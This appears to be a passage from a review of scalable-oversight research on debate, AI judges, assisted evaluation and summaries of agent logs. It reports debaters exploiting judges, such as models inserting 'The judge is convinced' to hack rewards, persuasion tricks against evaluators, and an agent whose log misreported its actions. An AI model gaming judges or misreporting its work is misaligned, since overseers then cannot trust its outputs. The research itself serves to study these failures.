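
Combining several people's judgments gave the highest accuracy of the methods that the study tried with people. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. A majority vote in each group was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident people raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the plain one, so the study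 provides almost no evidence that the weighting helped.

Most of the advantage over individuals comes from arithmetic. If three people judge independently and each is right with probability $p$, their majority is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

At $p = 45\%$ the majority is right 43% of the time, and at $p = 58\%$ it is right 62% of the time. Majority voting moves accuracy further from 50%, so a 13-point individual gain that crosses 50% becomes a 19-point gain for the group. The individuals in these groups gained 13 points. The voting result also reuses judgments from the debate conditions, including the main one, so it does not independently confirm that debate works.

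Group discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. After the debate, 127 participants talked in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to contribute. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

### Judge hacking

Training gives a debater the chance to learn what works on its evaluators, which debaters in the experiments so far have not had. If evaluators tend to make the same mistake, such as trusting whoever sounds more technical, training will reward the debater for causing it. Carro and colleagues call this judge hacking, a term from a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, which argues that systematic errors of judgment could let dishonest debaters win. Random errors are less dangerous, because a debater cannot plan to exploit them. Judge hacking is hard to avoid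 by training alone, because a trick that works once will keep working. As Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, debate training updates the debaters but not the judge.

Human evaluators certainly have weaknesses of this kind. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read a debate about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. The story had a known solution, but evaluators learned about it only from the debaters. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use a particular trick while keeping the other side's unchanged. They tried four tricks:

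- repeating an early piece of information so that it anchors the reader's judgment
- using fallacies, such as a false choice between two options
- adding technical or legal jargon
- making the argument longer

Across all four tricks, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, and none was statistically significant. Only 30% of evaluators identified the side that had used a trick. Those evaluators chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so noticing may offer some protection. People may also have called a side manipulative because they already disbelieved it.

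The tricks worked in a debate with an opponent, but the opponent could not easily expose them because its speeches came from the original debate and never responded to the tricks themselves. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and had moved none of them the other way. An opponent who could respond might object to the jargon or use it too. If both sides learn the same tricks, the evaluator may become less accurate without favouring the liar. Tricks are most dangerous when they help false claims more than true ones, but the study applied them equally to both sides.

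They also found that evaluators were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and only 41% of the time when it spoke second. If speaking order caused this gap, it would be a bigger weakness than any of the tricks. However, each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so the two stories in which that side spoke second may have been harder.

Researchers have seen debaters learn to exploit AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with known answers, but rewarded them according to an AI judge's verdicts, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). When a single model presented its answer with no opponent, the judge's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked early and fell. The model had learned to use impersonation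 and to add comments like "The judge is convinced". Training with an opponent reduced the problem. Wells and colleagues likewise found that debate training improved answers to mathematics problems, but their debaters still learned to exploit the judge.

Voudouris and colleagues propose diverse juries as a defence. By the formula for a majority of three, a trick that fools 30% of evaluators will fool 22% of three-person juries if the jurors err independently. But a trick that fools 60% of evaluators will fool 65% of such juries, so a jury does worse than a single evaluator. If the jurors all share the same weakness, they are fooled together and the vote changes nothing. Diversity helps if it turns a weakness that most jurors share into one that only a few have.

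The nearest thing to a test used juries of AI judges. Carro and colleagues gave some judges a true general belief and others a false one, and let them discuss each debate. Seven-member juries of different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion. Juries of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.9% to 48.1%, and their members tended to switch to the majority's answer whether or not it was right. Enlarging juries from three members to seven did not reliably help. The mixed juries also had varied invented personalities, so it is unclear which kind of diversity mattered. More importantly, the debaters were not trying to exploit the jury. A debater trained against a particular jury might find arguments that work on most of its members, however different they are.

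Longer debates are another possible defence. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that letting the first debater answer its critic helped more when the judge was weaker. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, which selected the answers an AI judge preferred, found that extra rounds reduced the harm when selection began to exploit the judge. Extra rounds had no effect for Elasky and colleagues, perhaps because their debaters were not optimised against the judge, and there may be little to rebut until a debater has learned to mislead.

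### AI judges in place of people

Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 of them, compared with more than 75,000 by AI judges. If AI judges responded to debate as people do, researchers could test new formats on them in an afternoon, and developers could use them to reward debaters during training. An AI judge that is more accurate than people would be useful in training, but it could be useless for predicting which methods help people.

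In the first large study of this kind, Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones on tasks that included mathematics, code and logic. Judges were generally more accurate with debate than with consultancy. But when the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge, debate offered little advantage over letting the judge answer directly, and it could reduce accuracy if the judge was the same model as the debaters or much weaker than them.

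Elasky and colleagues later studied when debate helps an AI judge. In their version, one model proposes a solution and a critic says whether it agrees. Debate helped with three pairs of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The gain came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, because the critic gave them something to check, such as an input on which a program fails. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Those judges also did less checking of their own once the critic had given its opinion, which they treated as testimony to summarise.

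Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The successful pairs were also the most capable, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account that adds mathematics problems, describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. The two explanations are hard to separate because a capable judge is also more likely to check what it reads.

In Carro and colleagues' study, AI judges gained less from debate than people did. When the researchers asked only for a verdict, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Much of that drop came from the order of the arguments, since Gemma was right 68% of the time when the true side came first and 27% when the true side came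 second.

The researchers had recruited people with different general beliefs, and they then gave models such beliefs by writing a true or false statement into each judge's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 responded in the opposite way to people. When it was given a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after a debate, whereas the accuracy of people with a false belief rose from 20% to 44% in the main debate condition. Consultancy raised the model's accuracy from 11% to 21% but did not help people. A researcher who tested both methods on this model would therefore have chosen consultancy, even though debate worked better for people.

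Rahman and colleagues reached a much more hopeful conclusion about AI judges. They gave GPT-4o personas based on the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. With debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. People were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

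The two studies disagree partly because Rahman and colleagues compare accuracy after the debate, while Carro and colleagues emphasise the change from before to after. Carro and colleagues' larger AI judges were also much more accurate than people after a debate when they had no implanted belief, scoring 79% to 96%. They had little room to improve because they probably knew most of the answers from their training. An AI judge can therefore be more accurate than people after a debate without having gained anything from it.

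The rest probably comes from the beliefs. The COVID-19 personas held general opinions about vaccines, masks and the origin of the virus, which left most of the specific claims open. In Carro and colleagues' study, the implanted statement usually implied the answer to the specific question, and before the debate the judges gave the matching answer 87% of the time. The judges had instructions to respond from that perspective and also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction, so the experiment may not imitate a stubborn person well. The choice of model also matters. Under the same instructions, GPT-4o, the model in the COVID-19 study, improved from 53.8% to 60.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve.

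The personas do not seem to have made GPT-4o judge debates more like the people they described. Its verdicts matched those people's verdicts 66.1% of the time with personas and 67.9% without. Two judges who are right 78% and 70% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would agree on about 61% of true-or-false claims. So most of the agreement between the persona-based judges and people comes from both being right fairly often, and the persona-based judges' verdicts are little help in predicting which false arguments would fool a person.

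## Conversation with the judged model and research guided by it

Evaluators can question the model whose answers they doubt and then decide for themselves. This is simpler than a debate, which needs two AIs and a set of rules. The first sandwiching experiment took this approach. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked people to answer multiple-choice questions with the help of an assistant that often got the same questions wrong.

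### Questioning an unreliable assistant

One task used MMLU, a set of four-choice questions mostly from practice papers for school, university and professional exams. The other used QuALITY, the source of the stories in most of the debate experiments. Reading one of these stories takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes per question, so they only had time to skim. The assistant was given the full text. It was a model with 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful.

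Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. They saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. Bowman and colleagues left out the best performer on each task, because these two scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the assistant. A sandwiching experiment needs people who know less than the model, but the researchers acknowledge that dropping the strongest participants makes it harder to see cases where help fails.

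| | Exam questions | Stories, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People questioning the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people who questioned it | 78.0% | 86.0% |

People who questioned the assistant scored about ten points higher than its best results. Each human score comes from four people and 100 questions, so that lead could be off by several points. Their gains over working alone were much larger, at 18 and 28 points.

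Participants said that on exam questions they learned to trust the assistant's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions before asking about the question itself, so that a wrong answer would not sway them early. They also asked about each option separately and reset the conversation in between, because the assistant tended to stick to its earlier mistakes. With the stories, they asked for a quotation and then searched the text to check that it was real. Even a paraphrase often contained an unusual term, such as "radium gun", that they could search for.

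Asking again helps little if the assistant makes the same mistake every time. One exam question asked which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment, and the correct answer was authoritarian. In separate conversations, a participant asked whether it was laissez-faire and whether it was authoritarian. The assistant said no to both, and the participant chose democratic. The participant could have noticed that the replies disagreed, since one ranked democratic leadership first and the other ranked "participative" leadership above democratic. But someone who had never heard of the experiment could easily take these as two names for the same thing.

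The assistant also changed how sure people were. On exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80% while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so people went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. The combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 questions but was right on only 81% of them. On the stories, calibration improved because people working alone had been much too unsure.

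### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found signs that the exam results may not show that people can supervise a model by questioning it. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

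This would happen if people used the strategy from the earlier example, answering what they knew and deferring to the assistant on the rest. They would ask little about questions they could already answer, and they would usually get those right. Longer conversations would be about the other questions, where they relied on an assistant that was often wrong.

Suppose a person knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions, and the assistant is right on a share $a$ of every kind of question. The rule then gives

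$$\text{accuracy} = k + (1-k)\,a = a + k(1-a).$$

The person does better than the assistant because they don't copy its mistakes on questions they know. They also do better than they would alone, as long as the assistant beats guessing on the remaining questions. A person who scores 57.2% on four-choice questions might know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. With an assistant that is right 57.2% of the time, the rule predicts that this person would score 76%, close to the 75.4% in the experiment.

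The close match is partly luck, because knowledge is rarely all or nothing and questions that people can't answer are probably harder for the assistant too. The message counts are not conclusive either, because people who were cross-examining the assistant skilfully would also ask more about hard questions. But the calculation shows that the exam result could have occurred without anyone catching a mistake by questioning the assistant.

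The distinction matters because the benefit of the rule disappears as models improve. Its advantage over copying the assistant is $k(1-a)$. For someone who knows 43% of the answers, that is 18 points when the assistant is right 57% of the time, 4 points at 90%, and less than half a point at 99%. In practice the advantage would probably shrink faster, because more of a better model's mistakes will be on questions that people can't answer, and an evaluator who follows the rule accepts all of those mistakes.

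The rule does not explain the story-reading result. Nobody knows in advance what happens in an obscure science-fiction story, and time spent skimming it for the answer comes out of the same five minutes as time spent questioning the assistant. In that task, Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between the number of messages and accuracy. A more likely explanation is that people asked the assistant for quotations and checked them. The assistant could find the relevant passage quickly, and people could confirm it without already knowing the answer. So the story task is better evidence that conversation can help people actually check answers, at least when they have the source.

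### Conversations with stronger models

A larger and more recent experiment suggests that people's advantage over the model shrinks when the model is better. In *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), 650 people worked on MMLU questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model. On the mathematics questions, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone, while people with Llama did no worse than Llama alone. Across all subjects, people with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%. People with Llama did worse than Llama alone on 39% and better on 44%.

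People noticed more of Llama's mistakes, but they had trouble getting good answers out of GPT-4o. The researchers looked at over 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o had answered the same question correctly in all 50 attempts on its own. GPT-4o gave the person the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. Most people had not passed on the question as written, and some had left out information needed to solve it. An evaluator who already has the model's finished answer would avoid some of this trouble, but could still have it when asking follow-up questions.

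Conversation with a model can even leave people worse off than having no model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study with 600 people per group, people who consulted one of three chatbots were less likely than a control group to identify a condition relevant to a medical scenario, and no better at deciding what care to seek. Participants were seeking advice, not judging the chatbot's work, so the study is only indirect evidence about evaluators.

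Recchia and colleagues ran a closer test, using questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. Each of the 192 participants got four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban. The assistant was GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew that it was usually right but not always. They were advised to use the techniques from the 2022 experiment, could not look anything up, and spent about seven minutes on each question. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

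People were right 55% of the time before using the assistant. Those who only talked to it reached 69%, significantly below the model's own 75%. Those who had also read the two arguments reached 73%, which was not significantly different from either the model's accuracy or the other group's.

According to the published counts, 72 of the 192 participants correctly answered the one question each had that the model had got wrong, a catch rate of 38%. Overall accuracy was 71%, so participants must have been right on about 82% of the questions that the model had got right. They therefore answered about 100 of those questions wrongly, more than the 72 errors they corrected.

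Of the 72 corrections, 40 came from skilful questioning, in which participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together information from several replies, or did both. In another 20, the model supported the correct answer during the conversation, although it had chosen the wrong one earlier. The remaining 12 came from slips, outside or prior knowledge, or conversations that produced nothing useful. So questioning revealed some errors, but people could not reliably tell when to overrule the model.

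Reading arguments for both answers may have helped people catch the model's mistakes. Those who read them were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, with no clear loss of accuracy on the others. This finding was exploratory, and the same people gave less accurate probabilities overall. The result is still a reason to show evaluators the case against an answer before they settle on it.

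Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions suits a model like GPT-3.5, which contradicted itself often. A model with a consistent false belief would give the evaluator no contradictions to find, and a deceptive model could avoid them. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's style of questioning on 72 new questions. Long conversations in the style of the most successful participant raised the model's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. They seem to have worked by making the model think for longer, which is useful but does not show that the participant was good at spotting mistakes.

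### Research guided by the model

People in that experiment could not check the model's statements against anything else. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave evaluators access to the web and much more time. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions again covered law, surgery and Lojban, but the Lojban questions were about translation instead of grammar.

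For each question, participants first gave the probability that each answer was correct. They then read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and revised their probabilities. Next, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without generative AI, and gave their final probabilities. Half the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up to check its answer.

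In one example, participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The translations differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 chose the version with *klaku* and translated *krixa* as "scream". Its first two suggestions were to look up these words, a sensible way to test the answer. The third was to check the words for "At the funeral, I", which were the same in both translations. A participant who followed that suggestion could confirm something GPT-4 had written without learning anything about which translation was better.

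The suggestions did not help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others ($p = 0.19$). In the first wave of participants, the guided group scored 72% against 74%, the early disadvantage mentioned above. In the second wave, it scored 75% against 74%. Between the waves, the researchers added a $15 bonus for each correct answer and stopped asking people to fill the remaining time once they had reached a conclusion. These changes may have removed a real disadvantage, but the second wave was also too small to rule out that one remained.

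The suggestions look slightly worse when measured by the final probabilities. Across all participants, people with suggestions raised the probability of the correct answer a little less than people without them. Both groups moved equally far towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, but the group with suggestions moved less when it was right. The suggestions seem to have made people doubt correct answers without helping them recognise wrong ones.

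Part of the problem was the quality of the suggestions. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, specialists judged whether each suggestion was likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. On average, only 39% were, rising to 55% among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Every question had at least one useful suggestion, but participants had no reliable way to tell which suggestions were useful. Following a list may also have taken time and attention away from their own ideas.

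Another ten people answered the questions using web search alone, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else. With so few people, the true average could be anywhere from about 64% to 82%, and the researchers did not assign them at random. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Most people who saw GPT-4's answers finished within a few questions of 36 out of 48 (75%), the score they would have got by copying every answer. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have helped people who were weak at research and held back those who were strong, but confirming this would take a much larger group.

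### When nothing contradicts the AI

In this experiment, participants on average became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident again after about 20 minutes of research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat to tell the two apart. The bonus in the second wave did not stop confidence in wrong answers from rising.

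Participants' explanations suggest why. Many looked for information that contradicted GPT-4, found none, and took this as evidence that it was right. One person who had accepted a wrong legal answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another, who had researched a medical question, found nothing that "specifically disputed" the AI's answer and concluded that it must be correct. A third followed the suggestions one by one and became more confident because the results matched what GPT-4 had written.

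Failing to find a contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right. Its strength depends on how likely the search was to expose a wrong answer. Let $a$ be the probability that the AI is right before the search, and $s$ the probability that the search would contradict it if it were wrong. If a search never contradicts a correct answer, the probability that the AI is right after nothing turns up is

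$$\frac{a}{a + (1-a)(1-s)}.$$

An expert whose search would expose 80% of wrong answers can reasonably go from 75% to 94% confidence in an answer if the search finds no error. A beginner whose search would expose only 10% should go from 75% to just 77%. Beginners will also find it hard to estimate $s$, the share of wrong answers their search would expose, and may treat 20 minutes of fruitless reading as a thorough check.

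Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what a person already believes. The comments fit this explanation, but the experiment does not rule out other causes. GPT-4 may have made its mistakes on questions where the web pages a beginner finds are also misleading. In that case, an unbiased person could also have become more confident in the wrong answer. A better test would have some people research the question before seeing the AI's answer and others afterwards.

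If seeing the answer first does bias evaluators, many real evaluations will be biased, because someone who checks a model's work normally knows or can guess the model's conclusion. In the debate and consultancy experiments, by contrast, evaluators usually did not know which answer the AI itself would have chosen. Recchia and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers also test new kinds of help on people who have already seen the model's answer and know that it is usually right.

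They also caution that their results provide little evidence about more elaborate methods or questions that are easier to check. Most of their evaluators were lay people assessing specialist topics, where an expert could have recognised many of the errors. The models date from 2023, and a current one would probably suggest better things to look up. It would also be right more often, which would give evaluators more reason to believe it before they began their research.

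## Summaries and records of long work

An evaluator who spends 20 minutes on a two-choice question can read everything the AI has written about it, but nobody can read all of a large code base or the full log of an agent that has worked all night. The usual remedy is to have an AI summarize the material. But the summary is also AI work that may be wrong, and the evaluator doesn't have time to check all of it against the original.

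### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, mostly using judgments from people who had not read the books. A person took over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, in total more than 50 times as long as a single task under the new method.

A program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage, then combined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13 and summarised each group, repeating this until one summary of the book remained, usually after four rounds. In each round, evaluators compared summaries of the same text, and the researchers used the evaluators' choices for RLHF. The researchers told evaluators to judge each summary only against the text the model had received, which after the first round was the model's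 own earlier summaries, not the book.

The researchers had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate summaries of the whole book from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. These readers also gave lower ratings than evaluators had given to any single step of the process, apparently including the last, in which the model writes the summary of the whole book. A summary can therefore seem good to someone comparing it with the summaries it was made from and still disappoint someone who knows the book.

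Wu, Ouyang and colleagues measured how much time the method saved, but they did not test whether the lower summaries made anyone a better judge of the final one. To do that, they would have had to compare the verdicts of evaluators who had only those summaries with those of people who had read the book. The training results don't settle the question either. Models trained on judgments from every level did no better than models trained only on the first dozen or so passages of each book and the one summary that combined them. The researchers also argued that a person could trace a doubtful statement down through the levels to the original text. They would have liked evaluators to consult the book when the summaries were confusing, but left this for later because it would have complicated the software and the task.

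### How an omission disappears

In an invented example, an AI summarises an eighty-page engineering report in three rounds.

| Level | Text |
|---|---|
| Page 61 of the report | The bridge passed every load test. We did not test vehicles over 20 tonnes. |
| Summary of pages 58–62 | The bridge passed every load test. |
| Summary of the chapter | Tests and inspections found no structural problems. |
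| Summary of the report | The bridge is safe for traffic. |

An evaluator who compares the last summary with the chapter summaries, or the chapter summary with the summaries below it, will find that they agree. Only someone who checks the lowest summary against page 61 can notice the missing limit, and they may think it too minor for a one-sentence summary. The limit becomes important only when the AI concludes that the bridge is safe for all traffic, and by then the evaluator can no longer see it. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues describe the same difficulty with mystery novels, where a detail may matter only many chapters later.

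Details can also disappear gradually. If each round of summarizing keeps 90% of the details that belong in the final summary, an evaluator comparing any two neighbouring levels finds only 10% of them missing, but after four rounds about 66% ($0.9^4$) are left.

Factual errors can survive in a similar way. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model had only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. An evaluator with the same passage could easily have accepted the summary, and evaluators at higher levels would have read about a proposal and had no reason to doubt it.

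An evaluator can look up a false claim, but an omission leaves no text to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026). A summary can therefore be accurate in every sentence and still leave out a condition that changes the meaning. In Saunders and colleagues' study, critiques helped people find omissions, but those people could read the whole passage.

Having a second AI check the summary may not help much. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied AI programs that write notes on medical consultations. They cite three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in such notes. In their own test, they removed, added or altered one fact in a copy of each accurate note and had AI judges score both versions. Across eight designs, the judges told the flawed note from the accurate one 79–94% of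 the time when the researchers had added or altered a fact, but only 50–63% of the time when they had removed one, where 50% is chance.

Detection improved when the AI first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with a missing fact, and it wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. People may be better at noticing omissions, since physicians in another study that Fox and colleagues cite caught planted omissions about as often as objective errors. That may not hold for a novel or an agent's log, which is much longer than a consultation.

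### What people miss in an agent's record

An AI agent leaves behind messages, commands, search results and intermediate files. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this material is often too dense, fast and scattered for people to follow while the agent works. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers rarely watched agents in real time and mostly reviewed the work afterwards.

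*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, can browse the web and run code. Its standard display lists the planned steps, describes every action, summarizes each group of actions, and keeps screenshots.

In the first study, participants used this display to run three tasks at once, and could step in to correct the agent. The result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Many of the mistakes were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three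 participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent added only two items to the cart but the log listed three, and the participant believed the log. The study had no comparison group, so it shows that people miss such errors but not how much the display contributed.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. The first was a flowchart of the main actions, and the second was a short text with links to screenshots. The third was a checklist of what a correct answer required, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum visitor would bring no guests. Participants judged finished answers and could still open the full record.

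| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

Each display came with its own three tasks, so the checklist may have led only because its tasks were easier. The participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, and a flowchart of the plan doesn't show this kind of mistake.

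The third study tested a new interface that linked the checklist to highlighted parts of the full record and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard display, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. Half the answers were wrong. Participants were right 77% of the time with the new interface and 73% with the standard one, a difference of two judgments out of 48.

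Those two extra correct judgments came from accepting more right answers, not from finding more errors. Participants accepted all 24 right answers with the new interface, compared with 22 with the old one. The published averages imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each. They recognised wrong answers faster with the new interface, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but with so few cases this difference could be due to chance.

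Participants' confidence also became less informative with the new interface. With the standard display, they rated their confidence at 5.0 out of 7 when they accepted a right answer and 3.6 when they accepted a wrong one. With the new interface, the ratings were 4.7 and 4.8, so they would no longer have helped a manager decide which approvals needed a second look. The rise for wrong answers is based on 11 judgments per display, and its confidence interval only just excludes zero.

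The green ticks on the checklist may be partly responsible. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met also got a tick. Many participants also redid the task in a browser, which may have evened out accuracy between the two displays. People with less time or interest would probably skip this check and might rely more on the ticks.

### Less time, more coverage or better judgment

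A summary can save time, let people review more of the work, or help them judge each piece better. Few experiments have scored people's verdicts on agents' work against a reference answer to test whether summaries improve judgment, and the recent ones are small.

In *HANSEL* (2026), Zhang, Hwang and Nam had 14 people check answers from web agents. An AI picked out the pages that an answer depended on and highlighted the relevant parts, keeping any filters and searches the agent had used. The comparison display had the full log and links to sources. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues had 20 people review office tasks using a chat, a progress list and the results, with or without an AI-made graph of the agent's steps.

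| Study | Wrong results caught, without → with help | Average time, without → with help | Confidence out of 7, without → with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 13 of 24 → 13 of 24 | 233 s → 221 s | 4.2 → 4.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 17 of 28 → 19 of 28 | 168 s → 130 s (correct judgments only) | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Wu, Wang and colleagues | 7 of 23 → 15 of 23 | not reported | not reported |

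Zhang and colleagues found that participants were clearly faster and much more confident. Participants also caught slightly more wrong answers and accepted slightly more right ones, but the overall gain in accuracy, from 75% to 82%, could easily be due to chance. Some used the selected pages as a starting point for their own checks, while others mostly confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions and then accepted its answer. The selection also missed about 14% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary.

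The graph in the study by Wu, Wang and colleagues appears to have helped people notice omissions. In one task, the agent should have saved lists of books to three sheets, but its instructions left out the sheet for non-fiction. The graph showed only two branches, and one participant remarked, "There should be a third branch." All five people with the graph recognised this failure, compared with four of the six without it. The graph helped less when the mistake was in the content. In another task, the agent accepted a fictional place in a job applicant's CV as a European location. Three of the six people with the graph realised that the result was wrong, compared with two of the six without it.

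Every run that participants reviewed contained a mistake, so the graph may have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling good work from bad. People who compared sources, such as the instructions and the finished spreadsheet, were right in 17 of 23 sessions, while those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10. Careful people may be more likely to compare sources, so the comparison itself may explain only part of the difference.

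It is easier to test whether people can find information in a record than whether they can judge the work. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, asked eight people questions about what an agent had done, such as how it had spent its time. With a better display, they answered 93% of the questions correctly instead of 80%, and took 90 seconds per question instead of 145. But a person can know what an agent did without knowing whether it was right. For instance, they may see that an agent dropped incomplete records from a data set without realizing that this may change which population the results describe. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether AI monitors could point out consequential decisions in software projects, but did not measure whether the monitors helped people judge the work more accurately.

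Summaries can be useful even if they make each judgment worse. Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours a week, and 5% of agents' logs contain a serious problem. Reading a full log takes an hour and reveals 80% of problems, while reading a summary takes five minutes and reveals 30%. The reviewer can read 40 full logs and find an average of 1.6 problems, or read 480 summaries and find 7.2. But if the summaries always leave out one kind of problem, the reviewer will never find it, however many summaries they read.

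*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used summaries to widen its search for misuse of a version of Claude that could operate a computer. An AI summarized each interaction, and many of these summaries were then combined into a report on what a user was doing. This can expose patterns that no single interaction reveals, such as a click farm, where each click looks harmless. The method also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically listed.

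Staff who compared summaries of single interactions with the originals rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge whether the use was harmful, but Sumers and colleagues did not report how accurately people judged users from the summaries. Reviewers opened the original interactions only if the report on a user suggested a violation. They could therefore catch false alarms but would miss harmful use that the report left out. The researchers then scored the system's classifications of users against the reviewers' judgments, which had started from the same reports. To estimate how much the summaries miss, reviewers would also have to read a random sample of complete records, including those of users whose reports looked harmless.

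## Verdicts, explanations and evidence in fact-checking

An AI fact-checker's whole output may be a few search results, some quotations, an explanation and a verdict, which is much less to read than an agent's log. Evaluators have time to read all of it, but showing them everything may not help them most, because they can copy the verdict instead of checking the quotations. Jain and colleagues tested which parts help by keeping the assistant the same and changing what evaluators saw.

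### One assistant, ten displays

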